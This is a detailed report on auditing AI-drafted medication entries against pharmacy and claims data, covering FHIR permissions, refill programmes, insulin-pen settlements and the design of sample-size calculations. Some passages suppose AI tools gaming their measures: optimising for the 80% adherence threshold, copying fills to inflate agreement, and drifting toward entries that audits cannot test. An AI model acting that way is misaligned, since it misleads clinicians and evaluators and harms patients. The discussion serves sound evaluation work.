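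An organisation that holds several copies of the dispensing record can also choose which one to use. In the Australian asthma study by Serhal and colleagues, the average proportion of days covered (PDC) was 14 points higher in national claims than in individual pharmacies' records. An organisation with both could switch from pharmacy records to claims and report the difference as an improvement, without altering any record. Agreeing on the source before the tool goes live would prevent this.

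### Separate record types in FHIR

FHIR is a standard that many EHRs use to share health data with other software. It keeps orders, fills and reports of medicine use in separate record types, according to *Resource MedicationDispense* from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR. With SMART, a companion standard, a health system can specify whether each application may create, read, change or delete each type of record.

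A sensible arrangement for a tool that drafts medication entries might look like this:

| Record type | What it represents | Drafting tool | Evaluator's software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedicationRequest | An order for a medicine, with directions | Can read orders and create drafts | Can read |
| MedicationDispense | The supply of a medicine, usually in response to a prescription | Can read, or has no access | Can read |
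| MedicationStatement | A report that the patient takes or has taken a medicine | Can read and propose entries | Can read |

With these permissions, the tool could draft an order for atorvastatin or add "patient reports taking atorvastatin", but it couldn't create a dispensing record. FHIR also has a fourth type, MedicationAdministration, which records that a patient took a medicine. Hospitals create this record when a nurse gives a dose, but normally nobody creates one when a patient takes a tablet at home.

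The permissions apply only to software that uses the FHIR interface. The EHR vendor's own built-in scribe, staff and overnight imports may save data in other ways. The health system also sets the permissions, so an outside evaluator should ask for a log of which users and software created or changed the records during the test.

A record's type also guarantees little about what it contains. In Release 5 of the standard, a valid MedicationDispense needs only a status, a medicine and a patient. The pharmacy, the days' supply, the date of preparation, the date of handover and the link to the order are optional. The two dates have separate fields, so a complete record can show that the patient collected the medicine. The standard also requires that handover not come before preparation. If the handover date is missing, the record has the same weakness as the Washington PDMP reports without a sold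 date.

An optional flag in MedicationRequest marks an order as "reported", meaning that the EHR holds a second-hand report rather than the original order. A program that ignored the flag could count a cardiologist's old prescription as the clinic's new order. The HL7 specification also allows a device to be listed as the requester. This could help evaluators find AI-drafted orders, but after a doctor signs a draft, the EHR may list only the doctor.

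### Fills copied into the EHR

Suppose an EHR contains a fill of atorvastatin dated 3 June. Even if the network delivered the record exactly as the pharmacy sent it, the clinic's staff or software may since have merged it with a duplicate, corrected its strength, moved it to another patient's chart or marked it as entered in error. Most such changes are legitimate, and some make the record more accurate, but they mean the clinic has altered the evidence meant for checking its own entries.

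The payer's original claim is stronger evidence than a fill record in an EHR because the clinic can't change it and a false claim is risky for the pharmacy. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly bills the federal government for something false can owe three times the damages plus a penalty for each claim ($10,781 to $21,563 at the rates in the Walgreens complaint). PBMs also audit pharmacies' claims and take back money when they find errors. Nobody gets paid for a fill record, so there is much less reason to audit one.

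However, the EHR's copy may be more complete, as it was in Blecker's comparison of records for blood pressure drugs. An evaluator could therefore count fills in the EHR, then check a sample against claims, choosing patients who used their insurance. If the EHR lists fills that the payer has no record of, the evaluator should ask the pharmacy about them.

If the clinic downloads the payer's claims, removes some patients and sends the evaluator a spreadsheet, the clinic has chosen which of the payer's records the evaluator sees. Getting the file directly from the payer avoids this problem.

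### Circular agreement

A medication list built from the fill history will match that history when checked against it, so the match is not evidence that anyone reviewed the medicines with the patient.

Suppose 200 patients recently filled a statin prescription, but 30 of them have since stopped taking the drug. At one clinic, an AI tool copies the fills into the medication list. At another, a nurse asks each patient whether they still take the statin and removes it from the list if they don't.

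| | AI tool copies the fills | Nurse asks the patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statins on the list | 200 | 170 |
| Share of fills that match the list | 100% | 85% |
| Patients whose entry is correct | 170 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The nurse's work is better but gets a lower agreement rate. A health system that chose between tools on this rate would favour copying. The clinic could also use the copied list to support a note that it had reconciled the patient's medicines after a hospital stay, and some quality measures count such a note.

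There can be good reason to copy from a fill history. It can remind a doctor of a drug that the patient forgot to mention, and many clinics want their tools to use it. HL7's draft of the next version of FHIR also allows copying. It describes a MedicationStatement as a report from the patient or another clinician, or an entry derived from other information, such as a claim or an order. If the EHR records the source of each entry, an evaluator can exclude the copied entries from the agreement rate.

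Without such labels, the content of the lists can suggest whether software copied them. A nurse who talks to 500 patients will almost certainly hear about some aspirin or vitamin D from a supermarket, some drugs that people have stopped taking and some tablets that they cut in half. If 500 lists contain only what pharmacies supplied, at exactly the prescribed doses, software probably copied them. This evidence is weaker if the tool also copies from old notes.

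Circular agreement can also start with an order. Suppose a doctor signs a drafted order for atorvastatin without noticing that the dose is wrong, and the pharmacy fills it. The EHR imports the fill, and the tool uses it to "confirm" the wrong dose on the medication list. The order, the fill, the claim and the list now all show the same wrong dose, and only the recording of the appointment would reveal the mistake.

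### Refill programmes and the 80% threshold

Refill programmes can raise adherence scores even when every record is accurate. Pharmacies can refill prescriptions automatically, doctors can order 90 days at a time, and insurers can phone members who are late to refill. These programmes can help patients, such as a shift worker who forgets to reorder or someone who lives an hour from the pharmacy, but they also produce fills for people who don't take the medicine.

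Automatic refills are the riskiest of the three, especially with home delivery, because the patient doesn't have to do anything. If a man takes one tablet every other day and the pharmacy posts him 30 every month, his PDC stays near 100% and about 180 spare tablets pile up in a year.

Health workers in the Netherlands reported something similar in *Feasibility study of a digitalized nurse practitioner-led intervention to improve medication adherence* (Hogervorst, Adriaanse and colleagues, 2021). Two pharmacies and seven general practices tried a programme for people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was poorly controlled. The software selected patients whose prescription fills covered less than 80% of days. Many Dutch patients with long-term conditions use a repeat dispensing service, which automatically generates a new prescription after a set time, whether or not the patient collected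 the last supply.

The staff thought this made the refill data untrustworthy, for two different reasons:

- **No collection:** The software could count a new batch without knowing that the patient had never picked up the previous one. A reliable handover date would fix this.
- **No use:** Some patients collected everything on time and took none of it. One pharmacist described visiting people at home and finding huge piles of medicine. A handover date wouldn't help here, because the patient really did collect it.

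Hogervorst and colleagues report that staff called the second group "false adherent" and believed these patients collected their medicine only to be registered as adherent. The pharmacist's account is better evidence that unused medicine piled up than that patients had this motive, since people may collect a repeat prescription out of habit or because the pharmacy sends an alert. The findings come from interviews and discussion groups with a few staff, so they don't show how common the problem is.

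The refill data also led the software to wrongly flag people as nonadherent when they were abroad, had moved to another practice, followed an unusual dosing schedule or had died. When nurses phoned patients to say that the pharmacy data showed nonadherence, some became defensive and insisted that they took their tablets. The nurses then cancelled those patients' appointments. Some of them may have been taking their tablets, but those who weren't lost the chance to talk about why.

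There is some evidence that adherence programmes can improve health. Hogervorst and colleagues cite a review of 52 studies in type 2 diabetes, in which 9 programmes improved both adherence and long-term blood sugar. Those 9 focused on patients who weren't taking their medicine and addressed each person's reasons. Serhal and colleagues cite earlier work in which support from pharmacists improved treatment outcomes. Both examples involve talking to patients, so they are better evidence for well-designed outreach than for automatic refills. The conference abstract mentioned earlier found less nonadherence among patients who used 90-day supplies, but patients who choose a long supply may already be more committed.

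A blood test can help show whether patients are taking more tablets or only refilling their prescriptions more regularly. If a programme raises the proportion of days covered (PDC) for statins from 70% to 85% and patients are taking more tablets, their average LDL cholesterol should fall. Unchanged cholesterol would suggest that patients aren't taking many of the extra tablets.

The 80% threshold also affects who gets help. Suppose three patients in a Medicare plan all have treatment periods from 1 March to 31 December. To reach the threshold, each needs 245 covered days out of 306. On 1 October, 214 days have passed, 92 remain, and all three have run out of tablets.

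| Patient | Days covered so far | Covered days still needed | What a phone call could do for the plan's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 210 | 35 | Little, because she will probably pass anyway |
| Ben | 160 | 85 | A lot, because one 90-day supply by 8 October is enough |
| Carla | 90 | 155 | Nothing, because only 92 days remain |

Carla has gone without her statin for the longest and may need the call most, but a plan trying only to raise this year's score would phone Ben. He counts as adherent if he collects 90 tablets on 8 October and never opens the bottle, but not if he collects them a day later and takes every one. If a developer tuned an AI tool on the plan's adherence score and used it to choose whom to contact, the tool would learn to prioritize patients like Ben.

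A plan can have good reasons to start with Ben, who has collected his tablets fairly often and may be easier to help. But an evaluator should look at the full range of PDC, not just the share of patients above 80%, to find out whether the outreach improves care. If many patients move from 75% to 81% while those below 50% stay where they were, the programme is probably aimed at the threshold.

Unused medicine also costs money, though the total is hard to estimate. Hovstadius and Petersson calculated that 48.5% of Sweden's spending on outpatient prescription drugs in 2006 was related to nonadherence. This figure follows almost entirely from their assumptions that patients filled 97% of what doctors prescribed and took 50% of the amount prescribed. Patients therefore took 50 ÷ 97, or 51.5%, of the medicine they were supplied, and the rest was unused. With assumptions that varied by drug and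 patient, the estimate fell to between 40% and 43%. The register contained the cost of the drugs but not how many tablets people took.

### Insulin pens and false days' supply

Pharmacies time automatic refills by the days' supply on record, so if that number is wrong, the refills come at the wrong time. The US government has settled several cases in which pharmacies reported the wrong days' supply for insulin pens, sometimes for a decade or more.

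The problem began with packaging. Insulin pens usually come in boxes of five, which hold 1,500 units in total. One patient in the Walgreens complaint had a prescription for 23 units every night, so a box should have lasted him 65 days. His Medicaid plan paid for no more than 30 days at a time. According to the complaint, this is what happened at Walgreens:

1. The pharmacy's software didn't allow staff to dispense less than a full box.
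2. When a payer rejected a claim because the box would last too long, staff sent the claim again with the same quantity but a days' supply that fitted the limit, such as 30.
3. The software saved that number and used it for every later refill.
4. It also used the number to schedule refill reminders, so the patient got one every 30 days.

The payer's own check also failed to catch the false number. New York's Medicaid programme refused a refill if the patient should have used less than 75% of the previous supply. This patient received boxes on 13 September and 10 October 2014, 27 days apart. By then he should have used about 42% of a 65-day supply, so Medicaid should have refused the second box. But 27 days is 90% of the false 30-day figure, and Medicaid paid. Another patient threw away unused boxes that cost about $400 each.

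Walgreens agreed to pay $209.2 million to resolve the insulin pen allegations, and a judge approved the settlement on 16 January 2019, according to DoD OIG's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $269.2 Million Recovery From Walgreens* (2019). The $269.2 million in the title includes a second settlement.

PillPack, an online pharmacy that Amazon owns, settled a similar case for $5.79 million in 2022. It admitted that from April 2014 to November 2019 it generally dispensed full cartons and reported too few days of supply (Axios, *Amazon-owned PillPack pays nearly $6 million to settle DOJ fraud suit*, 2022).

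In December 2025, CVS settled claims from 2010 to 2020 for $37.76 million. The Postal Service's inspector general republished the US Attorney's announcement as *U.S. Attorney Announces $37.76 Million Settlement With CVS For Over-Dispensing Insulin Pens* (2025). Among other admissions, CVS accepted that its automatic refill programme calculated dates from the days' supply that staff had entered. When that number was too low, the programme sometimes prompted patients to collect more insulin before they needed it. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a further settlement on behalf of a group of states in *AG Campbell Announces $36.5 Million Multistate Settlement with CVS* (2026). The two sums may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

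A carton was the smallest package of insulin on sale, so some PBMs let pharmacies report the maximum days' supply allowed even when it would last longer, as long as the pharmacy tracked the real supply and timed refills by it. The days' supply on an insulin claim can therefore be too low even if the pharmacy followed the payer's rules.

These errors could lower or raise adherence scores. If the 23-unit patient had collected a new box only every 65 days, when he needed one, each box would have counted for 30 days and his PDC would have been about 46%, although he never missed a dose. Because he came back every month after reminders, his PDC would have been close to 100%, with more than half of each box left over. The errors wouldn't have affected Medicare's diabetes adherence measure, which excludes anyone with an insulin claim. Inhalers and eye drops also come in fixed packages that last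 some patients longer than others, so their days' supply needs the same caution.

The EHR could have exposed the error in the claims because the clinic's order included the dosing directions. Payers couldn't see the error because pharmacies leave those directions out when they bill. A claim for 1,500 units over 30 days implies 50 units a night, more than twice the 23 units on the order. Someone who assumed the outside record was right might blame an AI scribe for correctly writing "23 units". Dividing the quantity by the dose on the order gives a better estimate of how long a box should last.

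### Claims for medicines that nobody collected

A false claim for a medicine the patient never received is more serious for anyone checking AI-drafted orders. The usual safeguard is a reversal, which cancels the claim, but it works only if the pharmacy sends it.

The government alleges that Walgreens billed Medicare, Medicaid and other federal programmes between 2009 and 2020 for prescriptions that it processed but patients never picked up. Walgreens agreed to pay $106.8 million to resolve the allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay $106.8M to Resolve Allegations It Billed the Government*. HHS-OIG's *Walgreens Agrees To Pay $106.8M To Resolve Allegations It Billed The Government* (2024) dates the action to 13 September 2024. Walgreens had already refunded about $66.3 million of the total. It also improved its pharmacy software and reported some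 of the conduct itself.

Walgreens did not admit liability and blamed a software error that affected a relatively small number of prescriptions, according to Claims Journal's *Walgreens Paying $106.8 Million to Settle Prescription Billing Fraud Charges* (2024). The article also includes an allegation that Walgreens resold the uncollected medicines to other patients. The Justice Department later corrected its announcement to remove an allegation that was not in the settlement, and the corrected version does not mention resale.

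Smaller pharmacies have faced similar allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Perfect Care Pharmacy had agreed to pay $360,000 to settle allegations that it billed Medicare from 2015 to 2022 for drugs it never dispensed. That settlement involved no finding of liability either.

When a patient refuses a medicine that an AI tool ordered by mistake, the order looks correct until the pharmacy reverses the insurance claim. If the pharmacy never reverses it, waiting another three months won't reveal the mistake.

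The settlements don't provide an error rate. They cover many years of billing, and a large sum can come from a small share of a national chain's prescriptions. An evaluator checking 200 AI-drafted orders will probably encounter few false claims, but those claims may be unevenly spread, because a fault in one chain's software can affect all its branches.

PBMs found some of the insulin errors through audits. At CVS, they repeatedly found errors and took money back, but the practice continued. Whistleblowers played a large part in the court cases. The Walgreens settlement over uncollected prescriptions resolved three private lawsuits, including one by a former pharmacy manager and one by a former district supervisor. Pharmacy staff can see whether a bag is still on the shelf, but a payer can't tell that from a claim. An evaluator without that access can ask the pharmacy for sold dates and compare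 them with the paid claims. If a claim is still paid months later and has no sold date, and the pharmacy normally records one, the evaluator needs to call the pharmacy or the patient before counting the claim as a fill.

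## Testing AI-drafted entries against dispensing data

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an audit comparing AI-written medication entries with claims or dispensing records. Researchers have tested AI scribes against what people said in the consultation (Fox and colleagues) or collected doctors' complaints (Dai and colleagues). Others have matched medication orders to pharmacy fills without checking whether software drafted the orders. A health system that wants to know whether its tool adds false entries will have to design the check itself.

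### Language models that read notes at UCSF

The closest existing work, from the UCSF team that produced the ear infection data, used a language model to read notes rather than write them.

UCSF's EHR stores delayed ("watch and wait") prescriptions the same way as immediate ones, so only the note shows which kind the doctor meant. Pourian, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *A SNAPpy use of large language models*, had a model sort the treatment plans. UCSF's *SNAP Into Action* (2025), the team's proposal for a follow-up project, gives the results. The model, GPT-4o run through the university's own AI service, Versa, agreed with two paediatricians' reading of the notes 98% of the time. It found 95.9% of the delayed prescriptions and correctly ruled out 99.1% of the others.

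The team then matched the model's labels with pharmacy data. *To SNAP or Not to SNAP*, a conference abstract by Pourian, Michaels and colleagues, also describes this method. The full study came out in 2026 and covered more than 4,000 visits. Families filled 66% of the delayed prescriptions and 77% of the immediate ones, according to Kennedy's article on UCSF's website, *Most Ear Infections Clear Up Without Antibiotics*. The model's mistakes can't explain that gap. At the error rates in the proposal, about 3% of the prescriptions it labelled as delayed would really have been immediate, which would change the 66% by less than half a percentage point.

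A language model can probably help an auditor work out what thousands of notes say, but it can't determine whether the notes are right. If a scribe wrote "start today" when the doctor had said to wait two days, the model would classify the note correctly and the error would remain.

One commenter on the proposal asked why UCSF didn't add a checkbox for delayed prescriptions. The team answered that busy clinicians might not use it reliably, and that a checkbox can't classify past visits. The same problem would affect an audit that relied on doctors to mark which entries an AI tool had drafted. The drafting software can record this automatically, but only if someone sets it up before the audit starts.

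### Setting up the check

1. **Label each entry by origin.** The software should save every draft next to the signed version and mark the entry as AI-drafted, edited or human-written. "Edited" should mean that the doctor changed the drug, strength, directions or quantity, not that they corrected a typo. The label should also include the tool's version, because an update can change its error rate.
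2. **Choose the drug classes and the matching rule.** The health system should write these down before anyone looks at the fills. Otherwise it could try several rules and report the one that makes the tool look best.
3. **Set a waiting period for each class.** UCSF's 14 days suit an antibiotic and Duke's 30 days suit a new long-term medicine. The claims then need time to settle, as late claims and reversals arrive.
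4. **Keep only pharmacies and patients with reliable data.** A pharmacy should have reported fills in every month of the study. If the fills come through the EHR, each patient also needs a triggering event, such as an appointment, after the waiting period.
5. **Compare the share of orders without a fill.** The comparison should cover the period before the tool arrived and clinics that don't use it.
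6. **Investigate the mismatches.** Someone reads the charts of patients with unexplained mismatches and contacts the patients if the chart doesn't settle the question.

Delayed prescriptions need their own group in step 2 because patients fill them less often. If 23% of a clinic's antibiotic orders are delayed, UCSF's fill rates imply that the clinic's overall unfilled rate will be about 2.5 percentage points higher than if every order were immediate. A tool that encouraged doctors to watch and wait could therefore appear to invent prescriptions.

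The drug classes should also include at least one that counts towards the clinic's quality score and one that doesn't. If someone has tuned the tool on a statin measure, unfilled orders should increase for statins but not for, say, acid reflux drugs. A broken data connection would probably affect both.

### How large a shift the comparison can detect

Suppose that a share *u* of genuine orders normally goes unfilled, and that a share *f* of the tool's orders are false. If nobody fills the false ones, the new unfilled rate *u′* is:

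*u′* = (1 − *f*)*u* + *f*

The orders without a fill consist of genuine orders that patients leave unfilled and false orders. For example, suppose that 5% of 1,000 orders are false and that patients leave 22.2% of the genuine ones unfilled, the rate from Duke. Of the 950 genuine orders, about 211 go unfilled. Adding the 50 false ones gives 261, or 26.1%. The rate rises by less than 5 points because some of the false orders replace genuine ones that would have gone unfilled.

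The number of orders needed in each group, *n*, follows from the usual formula for comparing two percentages:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*u*(1 − *u*) + *u′*(1 − *u′*)] ÷ (*u′* − *u*)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, which gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 0.84 is for 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of the given size four times out of five.

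| False orders | Expected unfilled rate | Orders needed in each group | Share of unfilled orders that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2% | – | 0% |
| 1% | 23.0% | about 45,000 | 4% |
| 2% | 23.8% | about 11,500 | 8% |
| 5% | 26.1% | about 1,900 | 19% |
| 10% | 30.0% | about 500 | 33% |

Halving the share of false orders roughly quadruples the number of orders needed to detect it. A single clinic could notice if one order in ten was false, but only a large health system would have enough orders to detect one in a hundred.

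These figures depend on several assumptions, and most of them make the check look more sensitive than it would be in practice.

The least realistic assumption is that nobody fills a false order. If the doctor signs it and the software sends it, the pharmacy will treat it like any other prescription. If 5% of orders were false and patients filled half of those, the unfilled rate would rise by only 1.4 points, and each group would need about 14,300 orders to detect the increase. If patients filled false orders as often as genuine ones, the rate wouldn't change.

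The formula also assumes that genuine orders go unfilled equally often in both groups. In Goldstein's study at Duke, the unfilled rate was about 10 points higher for children with public insurance than for those with private insurance. If the share of publicly insured patients rose from 40% to 60% after the tool arrived and the rest had private insurance, the unfilled rate would rise by about 2 points. False orders would cause the same rise if they made up 2.6% of the total. A drop in unfilled genuine orders can also hide false ones. If a tool suggested cheaper drugs and the unfilled rate for genuine orders fell to 20%, but 3% of the tool's orders were false, the overall rate would be 22.4%, almost the same as before.

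Statistical adjustment can remove some of these differences. A health system could build a model like Duke's from orders written before it adopted the tool, use it to predict the unfilled rate for the new orders, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. The model should leave out anything the tool might write, such as a new diagnosis.

Another assumption is that the orders are independent. The 3,404 orders at UCSF were for 2,930 children, so some children had more than one, and a family that leaves one prescription unfilled may well leave the next one unfilled too. Orders from the same doctor also tend to be alike. If each doctor contributed 50 orders, a correlation of only 0.02 between orders from the same doctor would nearly double the number of orders needed.

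Finally, Duke's 22.2% unfilled rate is for children starting psychotropic drugs. Detecting 5% false orders would take about 3,300 orders per group at the 34% rate found for adult opioid prescriptions, and about 1,400 at the 17% rate for stimulants. A health system should therefore measure its own unfilled rate first and, if it has a choice, start with drugs that patients usually fill. That baseline will include any false orders that people entered without AI, so *f* measures only the additional ones.

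### Choosing comparison groups

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change at the same time, as the data connections at UCSF's on-site pharmacy did. Adding a comparison with clinics that don't use the tool but send patients to the same pharmacy would reveal such a change, because those clinics' recorded fills would drop too.

Suppose the unfilled rate rises from 22% to 27% in clinics that adopt a tool and from 22% to 24% in clinics that don't. The health system should then expect a rate of 24% without the tool, and the remaining 3 points correspond to 3.9% false orders under the formula's assumptions. This comparison is safer but needs more data, because all four rates are uncertain. Detecting 5% false orders would take about 3,700 orders in each of the four groups, instead of 1,900 in each of two. Detecting 1% would take about 90,000 per group.

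*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared a similar set of groups: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a remote human scribe, visits without a scribe after the AI tool arrived, and visits without one before then. Doctors prescribed antidepressants in 5% of the AI-scribe visits and 6% of the visits in each of the other groups, but the differences were not statistically significant.

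Adding pharmacy fills to this design would provide much of the check described here, but the sample would be too small. Each group had roughly 5,000 visits but only about 300 with an antidepressant prescription. If 22.2% of prescriptions ordinarily go unfilled, the comparison could reliably detect false orders only if they made up about 13% or more of orders. The AI-scribe visits also had a lower rate of depression diagnoses than the other groups (9% compared with 11% or 12%). Either the patients were different or the tool changed what doctors recorded, and either could affect who gets a prescription and who fills it.

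Which doctors use the tool, and for which visits, can also skew a comparison of AI-drafted and human-written orders. The scribes that Dai and colleagues studied were available to doctors who opted in, and those doctors may have different patients from the doctors who didn't. Even a doctor with the tool may use it for simple visits and write the complicated orders by hand. The comparison would then partly be between simple visits and complicated ones.

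The main comparison should therefore include every order from a clinic, no matter how the doctor produced it. This dilutes any effect of the tool. If the tool drafts half of the orders and 5% of its drafts are false, only 2.5% of the clinic's orders are false, and each group needs about 7,400 orders instead of 1,900. Assigning clinics at random to get the tool now or six months later would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't reduce the dilution. A second analysis can use the origin labels to show whether any increase comes from the AI-drafted orders.

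### Reviewing the unexplained mismatches

Even a clear increase in the unfilled rate doesn't show which orders are false. In the example with 1,000 orders, 211 of the 261 unfilled orders are genuine if 5% of all orders are false, and 220 of 230 are genuine if 1% are false. Treating a missing fill as proof of a false entry would therefore usually be wrong.

Chart review can separate the two, and it requires far fewer orders than comparing rates. If 1% of orders were false and none of those was filled, a random sample of 300 unfilled orders would contain about 13 false ones. If reviewers found none in the sample, the health system could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its unfilled orders, or roughly 0.2% of all its orders, were false. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a false order.

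Checking an entry against the visit note is difficult because the AI tool may have written both. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the patient and clinician only touched on whether an earlier clinician had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the scribe recorded that the counselling took place at this visit. A reviewer who saw an aspirin entry next to that sentence would probably accept both. The reviewer needs the recording or transcript, so the health system has to decide before the audit how long to keep them.

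A reasonable order of work is:

1. Check whether the doctor cancelled the order or the electronic prescription failed to reach the pharmacy.
2. Look for a late fill, a different strength or a different pharmacy.
3. Compare the entry with the recording.
4. If the question is still open, ask the patient.

Dates need the same care. The scribe that recorded the aspirin counselling also changed "last December" to December 2025 in a different consultation, although nobody had mentioned a year. If a tool adds an unstated year to the date a patient started a drug, a genuine fill can fall outside the search window.

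The reviewers shouldn't know which entries are AI-drafted, since they might look harder for mistakes in those. They should also review human-written orders for comparison. Finding 12 false orders among 300 unfilled AI-drafted ones is less worrying if there are 10 among 300 unfilled orders the doctors wrote themselves.

Some cases will remain unresolved because the patient doesn't answer or no recording exists. The health system should report these separately and calculate the result twice, once counting them all as genuine and once as false. If the two results are far apart, the review is largely inconclusive.

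### What passes undetected

If a patient fills a wrong order, it counts as a match, so the health system should also compare a random sample of filled orders with the recordings. Without that sample, the audit would measure only the mistakes that patients or pharmacists had already stopped.

Entries that leave no outside trace are another gap, because the comparison of unfilled orders leaves them out. These include "patient reports taking" and, if the evaluator has only insurance claims, "bought for cash". Here is how a clinic's statin entries might change after it installs a tool:

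| Statin entries | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders | 630 | 640 |
| "Patient reports taking" or "bought for cash" | 70 | 210 |
| Total | 700 | 850 |
| Share without an outside trace | 10% | 25% |

The unfilled rate for orders could stay at 22% throughout. The check would then find nothing, even though 140 of the 150 additional entries are of a kind it can't test. This could happen without the developer planning it. If auditors questioned unfilled orders but not patient-reported entries, and the developer kept whichever version of the tool drew the fewest questions, the tool would gradually produce more patient-reported entries.

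Each month, the health system should track the share of entries without an outside trace for each drug class and each version of the tool. This takes little work because it needs no pharmacy data. It also takes only about 700 entries per group to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, with the same test and power as before.

A scribe that listens to every conversation may record more of what patients say, so a rise in unmatched entries doesn't prove that the entries are false. Reviewers should compare a sample of the new entries with the recordings and ask those patients what they take. A medication history network that includes cash sales can also confirm many of these entries, though not aspirin bought at a supermarket.

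The check also starts from entries, so it can't find medicines that the tool left out. Finding those requires checking whether each recent fill appears on the medication list.

### Privacy and consent

Most of the analysis doesn't require patients' names. Goldstein's team used de-identified records and restricted access to sensitive information, and Duke's ethics board exempted the study from full review because the risk to patients was minimal. For chart review and phone calls, however, someone has to know who the patient is.

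One solution is to give the analysts records with random codes in place of names, while a small clinical team keeps the key and identifies only the patients in the review sample. The tool's developer needs the error rates and perhaps some anonymised examples, but not the patients' fill histories. Withholding the histories also protects the test, because a developer who had them could tune the tool to match them.

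In the United States, a health system can generally use its own patients' records for quality improvement without asking each patient, but it might not be allowed to use every outside source this way. California's rules for its controlled drug database are much stricter, for example, and a contract with a medication history network may limit the use of its data. The health system should check that it can use each source before building the audit around it.

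Recordings need particular care because they include everything the patient said, not just the part about medicines. Patients should be able to agree to the scribe but refuse to let reviewers hear the recording. The audit can report how many refused and whether their unfilled rate differs from everyone else's. Keeping only a random sample of recordings, and deleting them when the review ends, would limit the damage from a data breach.

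### Patients wrongly labelled nonadherent

Michaels and Pourian suggest using fill data to alert clinicians when a patient appears not to be taking a medicine. This could help many patients, but the alerts will mislead clinicians when the medication entry is false. If a scribe records a statin that nobody prescribed, the patient will be flagged for not taking it. The doctor may then lecture the patient about a drug they never agreed on, and the word "nonadherent" may stay in the chart for years.

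During the audit, the label should be "no fill found", because that is all the data show. The result should stay out of the medical record until someone has spoken to the patient. The caller could first ask which medicines the patient and the doctor agreed on, then ask whether the patient had any trouble getting them. This gives the patient a chance to say that nobody mentioned a statin. It should also go better than the Dutch nurses' calls, which made some patients defensive by starting with the pharmacy data.

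Doctors also need some protection, and auditing a tool doesn't require ranking them individually. The UCSF proposal includes a possible display of how often each doctor's patients pick up their prescriptions, as a sign of how well the doctor explains them. With a few dozen orders per doctor, chance and patients' incomes could easily affect the pickup rate more than the doctor's explanations do.

### Patients without insurance

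A check that uses only insurance claims finds no fills for patients without insurance, so all of their genuine orders look unfilled. An AI drafting tool will therefore seem to perform badly at a clinic that serves many uninsured patients. Excluding these patients avoids the false alarms, but the check then misses the errors the tool makes in their records.

The two hospital studies provide little evidence about self-paying patients. At Duke, 8 of the 26 children from self-paying families (31%) had no recorded fill, but 26 is too few for a reliable rate. At UCSF, only 39 of the 3,404 orders were for self-paying patients, because nearly all children in California can get insurance. The unfilled rate for uninsured adults could be quite different.

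Auditors can correct this by using a source that includes cash sales, reporting results separately for each type of insurance, and reviewing extra charts from uninsured patients so that their group is large enough to interpret. Excluding patients who never came back to the clinic can cause the same problem, because they may have lost their insurance or been unable to afford another visit. The health system should publish how many patients it excluded from each insurance group and phone a random sample of them.

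Those calls need interpreters, because a quarter of UCSF's orders were for families who spoke a language other than English. Kennedy reports that doctors offered these families the watch-and-wait option less often. The study didn't record how ill the children were, so some of that difference may be appropriate. An audit that reached only English speakers would miss any errors a scribe makes when the doctor and the patient talk through an interpreter.
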